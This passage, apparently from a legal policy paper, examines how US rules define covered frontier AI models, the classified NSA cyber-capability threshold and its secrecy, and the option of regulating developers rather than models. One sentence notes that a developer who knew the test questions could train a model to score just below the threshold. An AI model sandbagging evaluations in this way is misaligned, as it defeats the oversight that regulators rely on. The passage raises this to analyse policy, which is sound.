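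Rulemaking procedure causes further delay. The public comment process that slowed the microcaptive rules would usually apply here too, and White House review of important rules typically adds several months. An agency can skip some steps for "good cause", as the bureau did in October 2023 when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule on AI chips. Slow updates have undermined technical definitions before. In the 1990s, US export rules defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed, and the government had to keep raising the threshold as ordinary computers caught up. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

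Since the paper came out, the Supreme Court has kept the intelligible-principle standard by six votes to three in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), with Gorsuch again in dissent, so the nondelegation risk now looks smaller. In export law, the government gave up a possible route to listing models when it rescinded the AI diffusion rule. According to Harvard Law Review, that rule would have created the control category for model weights. Without it, the bureau had no existing list to which it could add Anthropic's models.

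The basic definition of AI may change too. On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and asked for a draft statutory definition within 60 days. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that only Congress can change the existing statutory definition. If Congress did, every law that relies on that definition could cover different software.

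### The classified threshold

The federal government already has a capability test for AI models, but the public can't read it. President Trump created it with Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2, 2026, ten days before Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials.

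The order also calls for a voluntary framework. Under it, developers can ask the government whether a model they are building meets the designation. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to other "trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days of access, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The order sets no limit on the time between the release to partners and the release to the public.

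The order sets a capability threshold without a reference model. It doesn't mention compute, size or generality, so as worded even E could qualify. In practice E may be exempt, since Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report that the vetting would focus on US developers' top products and exempt cheaper software.

Other descriptions of who is covered don't agree. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a framework for models whose developers don't release their code. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reported in August that officials might extend it to open models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes covered models as general-purpose models that match or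 exceed today's most advanced ones, a definition closer to the EU's than to a cyber test. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) still listed the framework's coverage as an open question.

Developers can ask about a model in development, which resembles requesting an advance ruling, but the process lacks most of what makes such a ruling useful. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the order doesn't define "advanced cyber capabilities" or give the government a deadline to respond. Agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate", and the order gives developers no rights they could enforce in court.

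Formally, none of this violates anyone's right to fair notice, because the framework is voluntary. The order says it doesn't authorize a mandatory license. Just Security argues that the administration couldn't have created one without a statute, and the order cites none.

Still, developers have practical reasons to care about the threshold. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, and Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared it for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress describes this case and calls the arrangement a licensing system in all but name. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says a model designated as covered would be a strong candidate for export controls. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, expects that voluntary terms could become the standard for judging whether developers took enough care, even those that never agreed to the terms.

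### What needs to stay secret

Officials finished the framework around August 1 but didn't publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. The government replied on October 30 that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the records include a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

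There is a reasonable security case for some secrecy. A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn from them which attacks the NSA knows how to recognize. Semafor's column argues that the reviews are really meant to give the government a head start, which could help with cyberattack and defense, and that the government would want to keep such work private anyway. The government also told Protect Democracy that disclosure could cause "grave damage" to national security. Even the list of trusted partners is sensitive, because it would show hackers which organizations have access to unreleased models.

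But these arguments mostly concern the questions, the results and the partners, and are much weaker as reasons to hide the kinds of ability that trigger a review, the deadlines or the way to appeal. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes a White House spokesperson's reply to reporters who asked about the unclassified parts. The reply, that being unclassified didn't mean the government would broadcast them, states a policy and gives no security reason for it.

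De Mooy points out that the government has long published the thresholds that bring a product under export control, such as encryption key length or chip performance, while keeping its own assessment methods classified. The comparison is good but not exact, because an engineer can read a key length from a design, while a developer has to test a model to learn its cyber abilities. A published threshold is therefore little use without a test to go with it.

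The government could solve this with a public screening test whose cutoff is safely below the classified threshold. Developers whose models scored below the cutoff would know those models were outside the framework, while other developers would know to ask whether theirs were covered. The cutoff would reveal only that the classified threshold is higher, and the government could change the screening questions whenever they leaked.

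Secrecy also hurts some developers more than others. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House previewed the framework for selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organizations from the left and the right have asked for the framework's release. In a sworn declaration published by Protect Democracy (2026), Tom Chavez, who invests in and starts technology companies, said that in over 25 years he had never had to make those decisions under a federal framework that outsiders couldn't read. His declaration supports one side in the lawsuit, but it is hard to dispute that companies can't plan well around rules they can't read.

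Outside checks don't always require publication. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody is in a position to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and work with the agencies involved. Their review should make the decisions more accurate, but it would give developers no extra warning.

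### Covering developers instead of models

A law could avoid many of these problems by covering large developers and applying its duties to everything they build above some modest size. The White House took roughly this approach in its Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that six companies agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the companies as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports that they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. The accord has no enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes, but a statute could use the same structure and add penalties.

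Covering companies gives excellent notice, because a company knows its revenue and its AI spending before it starts a training run, and accountants can check both. Covering companies also makes many disputes about similarity irrelevant. If the law covers Anthropic, nobody has to decide whether Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model or two, whether Fable 6 is a successor to Fable 5, or how much fine-tuning creates a new model. Nor can the company escape its duties by distilling a large model into a small one, since they apply to the small one too.

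Some duties are better tied to companies than to particular models anyway. Protecting weights from theft, supervising AI agents inside the company and letting employees report dangers are ongoing activities that start well before any particular model is ready to be tested.

Disputes about corporate structure would replace some disputes about models. A company could put its riskiest work in a separate firm with little revenue, so the law would have to combine the figures for companies under common control. The law would still need the easier comparisons between a company's own models, for duties such as publishing a report when a new model is materially more capable than its predecessors.

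The main weakness is that dangerous models don't all come from large companies. The accord leaves out Microsoft, DeepSeek and Moonshot, although the Center for American Progress counts all three as frontier model developers. A statute with a financial threshold would probably include Microsoft but could easily miss a foreign developer with low revenue or a start-up backed by a few large investors.

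The five hypothetical models show the size of the gap. If a large company built A, the law would cover it without comparing it with L, but it would cover the same model built by a start-up for $50 million only if the financial threshold were low enough to include hundreds of ordinary software companies. B and E cost even less to build. C's maker may be one person with a few rented chips, and a thief who copied L's weights would have no reported revenue.

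A similarity clause could be limited to this gap. Large developers would have standing duties whatever their models' scores, and the agency would compare only other developers' models with L. Far fewer close cases would need testing, but most would involve small developers, which have the least money for testing and the greatest need for an early answer.
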